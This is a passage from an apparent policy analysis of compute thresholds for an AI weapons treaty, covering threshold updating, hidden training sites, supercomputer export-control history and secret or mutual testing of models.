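| Inference compute | Reports of unusually heavy use | Customers' activity; private copies would escape |
| Distillation | A fixed charge for each token from a teacher model | Where the training text came from |
| Narrow biological models | A limit of about 10²³ FLOP | Enough of the data to know which limit applies |
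| Hazardous training data | Compulsory filtering | The data and an agreed list of what to remove |
| Open-weight release | Notice before publication | Whether a published model was declared |

The biological limit may be worth the burden it imposes, because few groups train large models on DNA and many of them publish their work. But 100 H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in about a month, and satellites cannot find a site of that size. A developer could also mix in enough ordinary text to argue that the training data was no longer mainly biological. The parties could prevent this by counting only the compute spent on biological sequences, but they would still have to inspect the training data.

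Rules on small training runs are hard to enforce for the same reason. Cloud companies can help, because they know how many chips each customer rents. Ansari reports that programs can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy when nobody is hiding anything. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against customers who disguise their work. A customer could also divide a run among several providers.

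A compulsory filter would require governments to share sensitive information, which the compute threshold was supposed to avoid. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of terms from a restricted collection of more than 24,000 documents. Two rival governments would have to agree on their own list, and each would learn from the entries what the other considers dangerous. For nuclear weapons, the useful entries would be classified.

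Erben and colleagues suggest a way to look for dangerous models that the threshold misses without seeing the data. Regulators could compare each model's public test scores with its declared compute and investigate any model that scores unusually well for that compute. This would need no weapons questions and might expose false declarations. But if accurately declared models differ 41-fold in efficiency, many of them will look suspicious, and a small model that is exceptional only at weapons work may have ordinary scores on the public tests.

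The rule on open-weight releases is the easiest to check. Publishing a model without notice is a breach that everyone can see, and the other government can download the weights, count the parameters and run its own secret tests. But if it finds something dangerous, other people will already have copies.

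## Updating the threshold and combining it with secret tests

A treaty that keeps the sample clause's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP indefinitely will misclassify more models each year. It will miss more dangerous models as efficiency gains let developers train them with less compute, and it will cover more harmless ones as training budgets grow. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at dates up to August 2026, and their forecasts ranged from 25 to about 2,000.

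Drafters have several ways to keep the definition current, which differ in who decides and what they need to know.

| Rule | Who decides | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | The parties, once | Tests of models that exist when they sign |
| Scheduled reduction | The parties, once | A forecast of efficiency gains |
| Revision by a treaty body | Officials, subject to vetoes | Current efficiency estimates and test results |
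| The 10 to 20 most advanced models | Nobody, once the parties agree how to rank models | The training compute of every large model |
| Effective compute | Whoever measures efficiency | Developers' methods, or scores on an agreed test |
| Limits on research | Officials who approve techniques | Training code, and knowledge of what researchers are doing |

### A number that falls on schedule

The parties could write the reductions into the treaty when they sign it. If they expect a yearly efficiency factor of g, then after n years:

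threshold = 10²⁵ / gⁿ

After two years, the threshold would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at g = 3 and 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP at g = 6. Both sides can calculate the threshold from the date, and neither can block a reduction by refusing to negotiate, because stopping it requires the other's agreement.

The forecast behind the schedule may be wrong, and the error compounds each year. If the schedule assumes that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year and the true factor is 6, the threshold will be eight times too high after three years. A schedule also cannot account for sudden gains in efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

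The rate could also change because AI systems are doing more of the research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, finds limited evidence on whether this is already speeding up progress in general. Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, but the institute thinks acceleration becomes more likely as companies approach full automation of research. If progress does accelerate, a schedule based on past rates would update the threshold too slowly.

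Lowering the threshold also brings older models under the treaty. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the treaty's first month. The model is exempt then, but at g = 3 the treaty would cover it two years later, even though it had not changed. Erben and colleagues would lower a threshold only as a last resort, partly for this reason. Drafters can avoid this by holding each model to the threshold in force when its last training run ended. Developers would then have an incentive to backdate their models, so they should have to give the other side a hash of the weights when training ends.

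### Officials who can change the number

A treaty body could revise the threshold as evidence arrives. Erben and colleagues compare reviews at fixed intervals with continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. Fixed reviews are predictable, but developers can time their training runs around them. A permanent body can react faster and build expertise, but its changes may suddenly cover models that developers have already planned. Under either system, companies can disclose information selectively to influence the result. Erben and colleagues lean towards the permanent body.

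Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. Erben and colleagues say a training run typically takes two to six months, so a developer could often wait out an emergency reduction with little disruption. And if most of the models between the old and new thresholds came from one country, that country would have a reason to veto the change.

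The body in MIRI's draft would at least have good evidence, because developers would have to show it the code and data for every training run above 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the prohibited level, and give it copies of the model on request. If a treaty required reports only above its threshold, officials would have no information about the models just below it, which they need to study before lowering the threshold. Drafters should therefore require some reporting on models in a band below the threshold, even if no other duties apply to those models.

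A distrustful party could check the reported runs and vote, but it could not tell whether the other side had vetoed a change because of the evidence or to protect its own companies.

### The most advanced models

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a particular level of capability. The compute used to train the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year, so the threshold would have to rise at about the same rate. If it is reviewed every six months, they suggest allowing for a doubling each time. The threshold could also update automatically, staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

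This rule moves the threshold in the wrong direction for a weapons treaty. If the threshold rises 4.5-fold a year while the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls sixfold, the ratio between them grows 27-fold a year. The treaty would stop covering a model that could help with a pathogen once companies had trained enough larger models.

The automatic version is also easy to exploit. A country that announced a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would raise the threshold to 10²⁷ and exempt most of its other models. Inspectors would have to check whether developers had exaggerated their training compute, not only whether they had understated it. They also could not rank a model they did not know about.

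The recommendation makes more sense for the EU, which can still designate an older or smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. It would also suit a treaty meant only to warn of surprises from frontier models.

### Measuring better methods, or restricting them

If the threshold were in effective compute, the parties could account for more efficient training methods without changing the number. Suppose they set it at 10²⁵ FLOP, measured against the training methods of 2026. A developer later trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using methods that are five times as efficient. The model counts as 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the treaty covers it.

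Someone has to establish that the factor is five, and the developer has an incentive to claim it is two. Another state could refute this only by seeing the methods, which would expose valuable trade secrets, or by measuring the model on an agreed test, which would bring back the problem of choosing a test. The factor may also depend on the size of the model, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they compared the transformer with an older design. The parties could avoid these disputes by applying the same factor to every developer in a given year, but this would be equivalent to lowering the threshold on a schedule.

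MIRI would instead try to stop methods from improving. Its draft restricts research towards superintelligence and allows training runs above 10²² FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would read the training code to check compliance. If this worked, g would fall close to 1 and the threshold could stay the same. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary, because otherwise consumer computers could eventually train dangerous models.

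The list is easier to enforce than the broader ban on research. Inspectors can read the code for a declared run, but a researcher can have an idea without using a computer. Scher and colleagues reply that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Developers could also test new methods in runs below 10²² FLOP, which nobody would monitor.

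The list also weakens secrecy, because a laboratory that wanted approval for a new technique would have to explain it to officials from a rival country. A weapons laboratory's code and data might contain the knowledge that the compute threshold was supposed to protect.

### Lower thresholds and hidden facilities

Lowering the threshold makes it harder to verify, because smaller clusters can reach it. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. If a dangerous capability takes that much compute today and the compute needed falls sixfold a year, about 280 chips could produce it in the same time two years from now.

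The table shows how many H100s would be needed to train the model in 29 days at different rates of efficiency gain.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10,000 | 3,300 | 1,100 | 370 |
| 6-fold | 10,000 | 1,700 | 280 | 46 |
| 16-fold | 10,000 | 630 | 39 | 2 |

A site with 280 chips would draw about 0.3 MW, far below the detection limit of roughly 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary commercial buildings use about as much electricity as the smaller data centres. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

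A cheat needs the same 280 chips to train the model whether or not the parties lower the threshold. The treaty does not cover the model if the threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP, and lowering it to 2.8 × 10²³ would cover the model, but inspectors probably wouldn't find it. A lower threshold still helps with companies that intend to comply, which may be enough in a treaty that only requires notification. In a ban, it could leave the side that complies worse off than before.

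The conflict limits how long any single threshold can work. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the parties cannot enforce a threshold below 10²⁵ against hidden sites. A threshold can then be both low enough and enforceable for about two years at g = 3, or 15 months at g = 6. Better chips would shorten this period because a hidden site of a given size could do more computation, while better intelligence about hidden sites would lengthen it.

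The chip registry partly solves this problem. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip is registered, inspectors need to search only for chips that existed when the treaty began. It would make sense to do most of that searching in the first year or two, while a hidden site still has to be large to be useful. But 280 chips are only about 1/72,000 of the world's frontier AI chips, so the registry would have to be almost complete.

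The parties could also set two thresholds. The lower one would apply in declared data centres, where inspectors already work. Governments would be answerable for hidden training runs only above the higher threshold. This would match the treaty's obligations to what inspectors can do, but it would give an advantage to whichever country has more undeclared chips.

### Export controls on supercomputers

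The United States has tried before to keep a compute limit up to date. In the 1990s and 2000s it required licences to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, because these machines could help design weapons. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), so this hardware limit was more like a limit on FLOP/s than on training compute.

| Date | Speed above which exports to countries such as China and Russia needed a licence |
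|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| February 2006 | 0.75 Weighted TeraFLOPS, a new unit |

The limit rose 27-fold in the six years to 2002, doubling about every 15 months, mainly because fast computers had become common. In 1998 GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, recorded the argument that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would become "increasingly ineffectual" and burden the computer industry. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Many would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

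Buyers could also get around a limit on each computer's speed by linking ordinary, permitted computers into a cluster that worked as a supercomputer.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* reports that Congress reversed some of the earlier loosening of export controls after American supercomputers reached Russian and Chinese military research facilities. But the limits soon began rising again. The Federal Register (1999) describes an increase to 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers, with a lower limit kept for military ones. By then the government had promised to review the limits every six months, and the Federal Register (2000) describes the increase to 28,000 as part of that policy. *High Performance Computer Export* shows that the limit was 85,000 early the next year, so it had to triple within half a year even with six-monthly reviews.

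International revision was slower. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of exporting countries coordinates export controls, revised its control list in December 2002. *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the United States adopted the revision in its regulations a year later, raising its general control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The delay occurred even though these countries agreed on the direction of change.

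An AI treaty aimed at weapons would need to lower its compute threshold over time, whereas the export limit on computers rose because it was pointless to deny China a computer that it could buy elsewhere. The spread of AI capabilities also makes a low threshold harder to enforce, but a model that helps develop a pathogen remains dangerous when more people have it. Negotiators should still expect developers to argue, as exporters did, that restricting what is available elsewhere is pointless, and each reduction would bring more developers under the treaty. The export limits are a better precedent for a rule meant to cover only the most advanced models, because that threshold would also rise.

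In 2006 the US government replaced MTOPS with Weighted TeraFLOPS, which counts trillions of floating-point operations per second and adjusts for the type of processor. The Wassenaar countries had agreed this change the previous December, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) added it to American rules. Officials expected the new unit to separate specialised supercomputers from ordinary commercial machines more accurately.

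The change of unit also relaxed the controls. GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006) looked at 29 computers that the government had licensed since 2002 with extensive conditions. Under the new limit, exporters could have sent 28 of them to countries such as China and Russia without a licence. If a treaty switched from training compute to effective compute, its parties could hide a similar relaxation in the conversion. Before they agree to switch, they should publish a list of the known models that the treaty would cover under each definition.

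### How secrecy returns

Someone must choose between a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and one of 10²⁵, and the best evidence of what models trained with those amounts of compute can do may come from the secret tests, which cannot be shared. The same problem arises every time the parties want to change the threshold.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the kind of reasoning that should support a threshold. The reasoning starts with a level of risk that society will not accept, expressed as the likelihood and severity of some harm. In British nuclear regulation, for instance, a plant poses an unacceptable risk if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a year. For AI, the harm might be a terrorist acquiring a biological weapon. The next step is to work out which model capabilities would raise the risk to an unacceptable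 level.

To define covered models by compute, the parties to a treaty also have to work out how much compute produces dangerous capabilities. Rivals could agree openly on what harm is unacceptable, and perhaps on a general description of the capabilities, but they could not openly compare the test results that connect capabilities to compute. Koessler and colleagues warn that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, so even governments that shared all their evidence might disagree.

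The export controls show how hard it can be to justify a number even within one government. In August 2002, GAO's *Export Controls* noted that the case for 190,000 MTOPS had focused on how widely available such computers were, although the law also required the president to consider all their potential military uses and the effect on national security. Four years later, GAO found that the government had again not done this properly for the limit of 0.75 Weighted TeraFLOPS. Officials compared several possible limits but kept no record of how they chose that one. They also relied on a public list of supercomputers whose entries were largely self-reported.

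The Commerce and Defense departments rejected the criticism, saying that officials had compared information from industry, universities and intelligence agencies. The Defense Department added that computers had too many military uses, and were changing too fast, for anyone to analyse them all. This point is fair and applies at least as strongly to AI. But if American auditors who could interview the officials could not reconstruct the choice, China would have little chance of checking an American proposal based on classified tests.

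A single compute threshold may also fit some countries better than others. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that simulating a nuclear explosion requires data from real tests as well as a fast computer. The same machine was therefore more useful to a country that had tested nuclear weapons. Likewise, a laboratory with classified weapons data might build a dangerous model with much less compute than a commercial company would need.

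A proposal to change the threshold can itself reveal a secret test result. If a small open model were released and the United States asked a month later to lower the threshold tenfold, China could reasonably infer that the model had done well on an American weapons test. China might then start looking for the capability the Americans had found.

Private tests on open models would give each government a number to propose. To stop either from adjusting its number after seeing the other's, the parties could follow these steps:

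1. They choose open models whose training compute both sides accept.
2. Each runs its own secret tests on all of them.
3. Each writes down the lowest training compute at which it found dangerous help, adds some random text so that nobody can guess the number, and gives the other side a hash of the result.
4. Both reveal their numbers at the same time.

If the two numbers are close, each side has some reason to think the other tested honestly. If they are far apart, such as 10²⁴ from the United States and 10²⁶ from China, each side can use its own questions to retest models near the other's number. Repeating the exercise every year would also show how fast the compute needed to train a model that can help with weapons is falling, which the usual estimates of g do not measure.

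A state can still pick a number that suits its companies, and the results may not apply to closed models built with better methods. Erben and colleagues would raise a threshold if tests of the covered models consistently showed little risk. If the tests were secret, a country could report little risk just to free its own developers from the treaty's rules.

### A public screen and secret tests

Several designs use compute to decide when secret tests are needed. In August, De Mooy (2026) proposed one for domestic use in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, which discusses Executive Order 14409. She argued that the government could keep its cyber benchmarks classified but publish a screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know which models it will review. Her precedent is export control, where the government published limits on computer performance and encryption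 key length but kept its assessment methods secret.

De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". She would therefore combine it with tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for significant changes after training, and authority to update the criteria. Reviewers would also have to consider how the developer releases the model and how many people it reaches.

With a public screen in a treaty, both sides could see which models required a review, but they could not use it to judge the quality of each other's secret reviews. GAO's criticisms also show that officials can publish a limit without a sound basis for it.

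A treaty would also have to settle what happens if the reviewing state does not finish the review on time. De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. This default protects American companies from indefinite delay. A rival government would want the opposite default, because otherwise the reviewing state could approve a dangerous model by doing nothing.

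In the simplest international version, each state would test its own models. When a model crossed the compute threshold, the state would have to notify the other side, run its secret tests by a deadline, and report only whether the model needed restrictions. The other side could check the training compute, whether the notice and report arrived on time, and whether the developer applied any public restrictions. But it could not confirm that the state had run the tests or reported the result honestly.

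A state gains more from a false favourable result when that result removes stronger restrictions. The treaty should therefore not let a favourable result remove every duty. For example, a state that declared its model harmless might be released from further reports but still have to protect the weights from theft.

Independent assessors could make a false report riskier. For this role in the United States, the Federation of American Scientists recommends federally funded research centres. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. If each country appointed such a centre to confirm that its tests had followed the agreed procedure, more people would have to take part in a deception, but the other country would still have to trust the centre's report.

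### Testing each other's models

A state learns much more if it can test the other side's models itself, because it knows what its own questions measure and does not have to rely on a foreign government's honesty. Both countries can already test models that anyone can buy or download, but only after the developer has released them, and a commercial model's refusals may hide what it can do.

Testing before release requires access that governments have been reluctant to give even to allies. MIRI's draft comes closest to providing it. Its technical body could obtain copies of any model trained with more than 10²² FLOP, including the final version, and the draft provides for evaluations of these models. The body would also share information about declared runs with the United States and China. But the draft bans ordinary training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so developers would mostly hand over models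 well behind the 2025 frontier. Under a treaty that allowed larger runs, the body would receive the most valuable models in the world, and one leak could end a developer's lead.

Mutual testing also makes it hard for a country to prove that its objection to a model is justified. Suppose China tests an American model and announces that the model can help produce a nerve agent. China cannot reveal its test questions without spreading dangerous knowledge, and the Americans may suspect that it wants to delay a competitor. The treaty could allow each side a small number of unexplained objections a year, for example three, each of which would briefly delay a model's release. This quota would limit the damage a dishonest objector could do and encourage both sides to save their objections for serious cases.

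### Designating models below the threshold

None of these designs deals with models trained on too little compute to require notification. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, and a treaty body could have a similar power. But the Commission has legal authority over developers who offer their models in the EU, while a treaty body has only the authority its members give it. If both members must agree to a designation, either can block the designation of its own models.

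A drafter could borrow MIRI's 30-day emergency rule. A model's designation would take effect at once and lapse after 30 days unless the owner's government agreed to extend it. The accusing state would name the danger only in general terms, such as help with growing a virus, and the owner's government would run its own tests for it.

The accusing state could check that the temporary restrictions were in force. If the model was open, it could also retest the model. For a closed model, it would have to trust the other government's answer at the end of the 30 days. That government has good reason to take a warning about terrorists seriously, because they could attack its own citizens. It has much less reason to cooperate if the model belongs to its own weapons laboratory.
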